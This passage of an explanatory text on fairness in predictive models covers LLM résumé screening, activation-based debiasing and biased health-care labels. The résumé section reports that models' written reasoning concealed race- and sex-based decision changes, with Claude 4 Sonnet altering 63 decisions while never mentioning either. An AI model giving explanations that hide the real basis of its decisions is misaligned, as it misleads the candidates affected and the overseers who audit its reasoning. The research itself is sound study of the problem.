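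Developers can also change the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that cropping X-rays to the lungs reduced how much racial information models encoded without reducing overall diagnostic accuracy. Given the results above, encoding less of it doesn't guarantee more equal errors across racial groups.

### Language models that screen job applicants

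Language models can also infer race and sex from small clues. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. They changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman.

With simple instructions and a warning against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. The same warning no longer worked, and the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

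When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared in the three commercial systems. It returned under instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, whereas the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had favoured white-sounding names. Removing the diversity language from one company's description made little difference.

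The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the suggested race or sex changed, but race and sex never appeared in its reasoning. Models were still biased when the résumés had no names. If a résumé listed membership of a college's alumni group, they favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

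Karvonen and Marks then removed information about race and sex from inside the models whose weights were publicly available. For race, they ran each model on artificial examples that differed in the race of the person described. As in Fein and colleagues' correction for length, the difference between the average activations for the two groups gave a direction u of length 1. But Karvonen and Marks moved activations to the midpoint b between the two averages along u, replacing each activation v with

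v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the averages along u are 2 for one group and 6 for the other, b is 4. The formula then sets every activation to 4 along u and leaves the other directions unchanged. Setting the value to zero instead made some models unable to give valid answers.

The method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other examples. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it, rather than responding only to the college's prestige. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

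These results are more encouraging than those of an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan, whose method roughly halved racial bias in two small models but did not work well across different prompts. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and two sexes, and mostly left out job descriptions. An employer also can't apply the method to a commercial model without access to its activations. Small changes in the prompt made the bias appear or disappear, so the size of the gaps in these 2024 and 2025 models is a poor guide to newer models.

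### When the model predicts the wrong thing

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

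The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. A simplified causal graph looks like this:

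illness → cost ← access to care ← race

Removing shortcuts would not have fixed this problem, because even a perfect prediction of cost would underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias only because they had a separate measure of health.

The researchers estimated that selecting equally sick patients at the same rate would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The remedy was to change the label that the model was trained to predict. In a separate comparison, Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked in the top 3% by a model that predicted cost, and 26.7% when the model predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted a combination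 of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

### Deleting the attribute, and when to use it

The algorithm that predicted costs did not use race as an input. Deleting a protected attribute does not correct a biased label, and it often leaves other inputs that a model can use to infer the attribute. These inputs can be less obvious than a college's name. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity using only vital signs, which are routine measurements such as heart rate.

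If an organisation deletes the protected attribute from its records, it can no longer check whether the model makes more errors for some groups than others. It can keep race and sex for audits without giving them to the predictive model.

A model should sometimes use a protected attribute. Asian people tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower body weight than white people. The American Diabetes Association therefore recommends considering diabetes tests for adults with other risk factors if their body-mass index is 25 or higher, or 23 or higher for Asian Americans. A single cut-off of 25 would miss some Asian patients who need a test.

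Using race can also compensate for records that are less reliable for one group. In 2024, Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson studied predictions of colorectal cancer among almost 78,000 US adults. A family history of the disease predicted it less well for Black participants, perhaps because their recorded family histories were less complete. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race made the predictions for them more accurate and placed more of them in the high-risk group, which could help them get screened.

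Using race can build a mistaken assumption into care. For years, a standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. This made their kidneys look healthier and could delay referral for a transplant. In 2021, a US task force recommended replacing it with an equation that does not include race.
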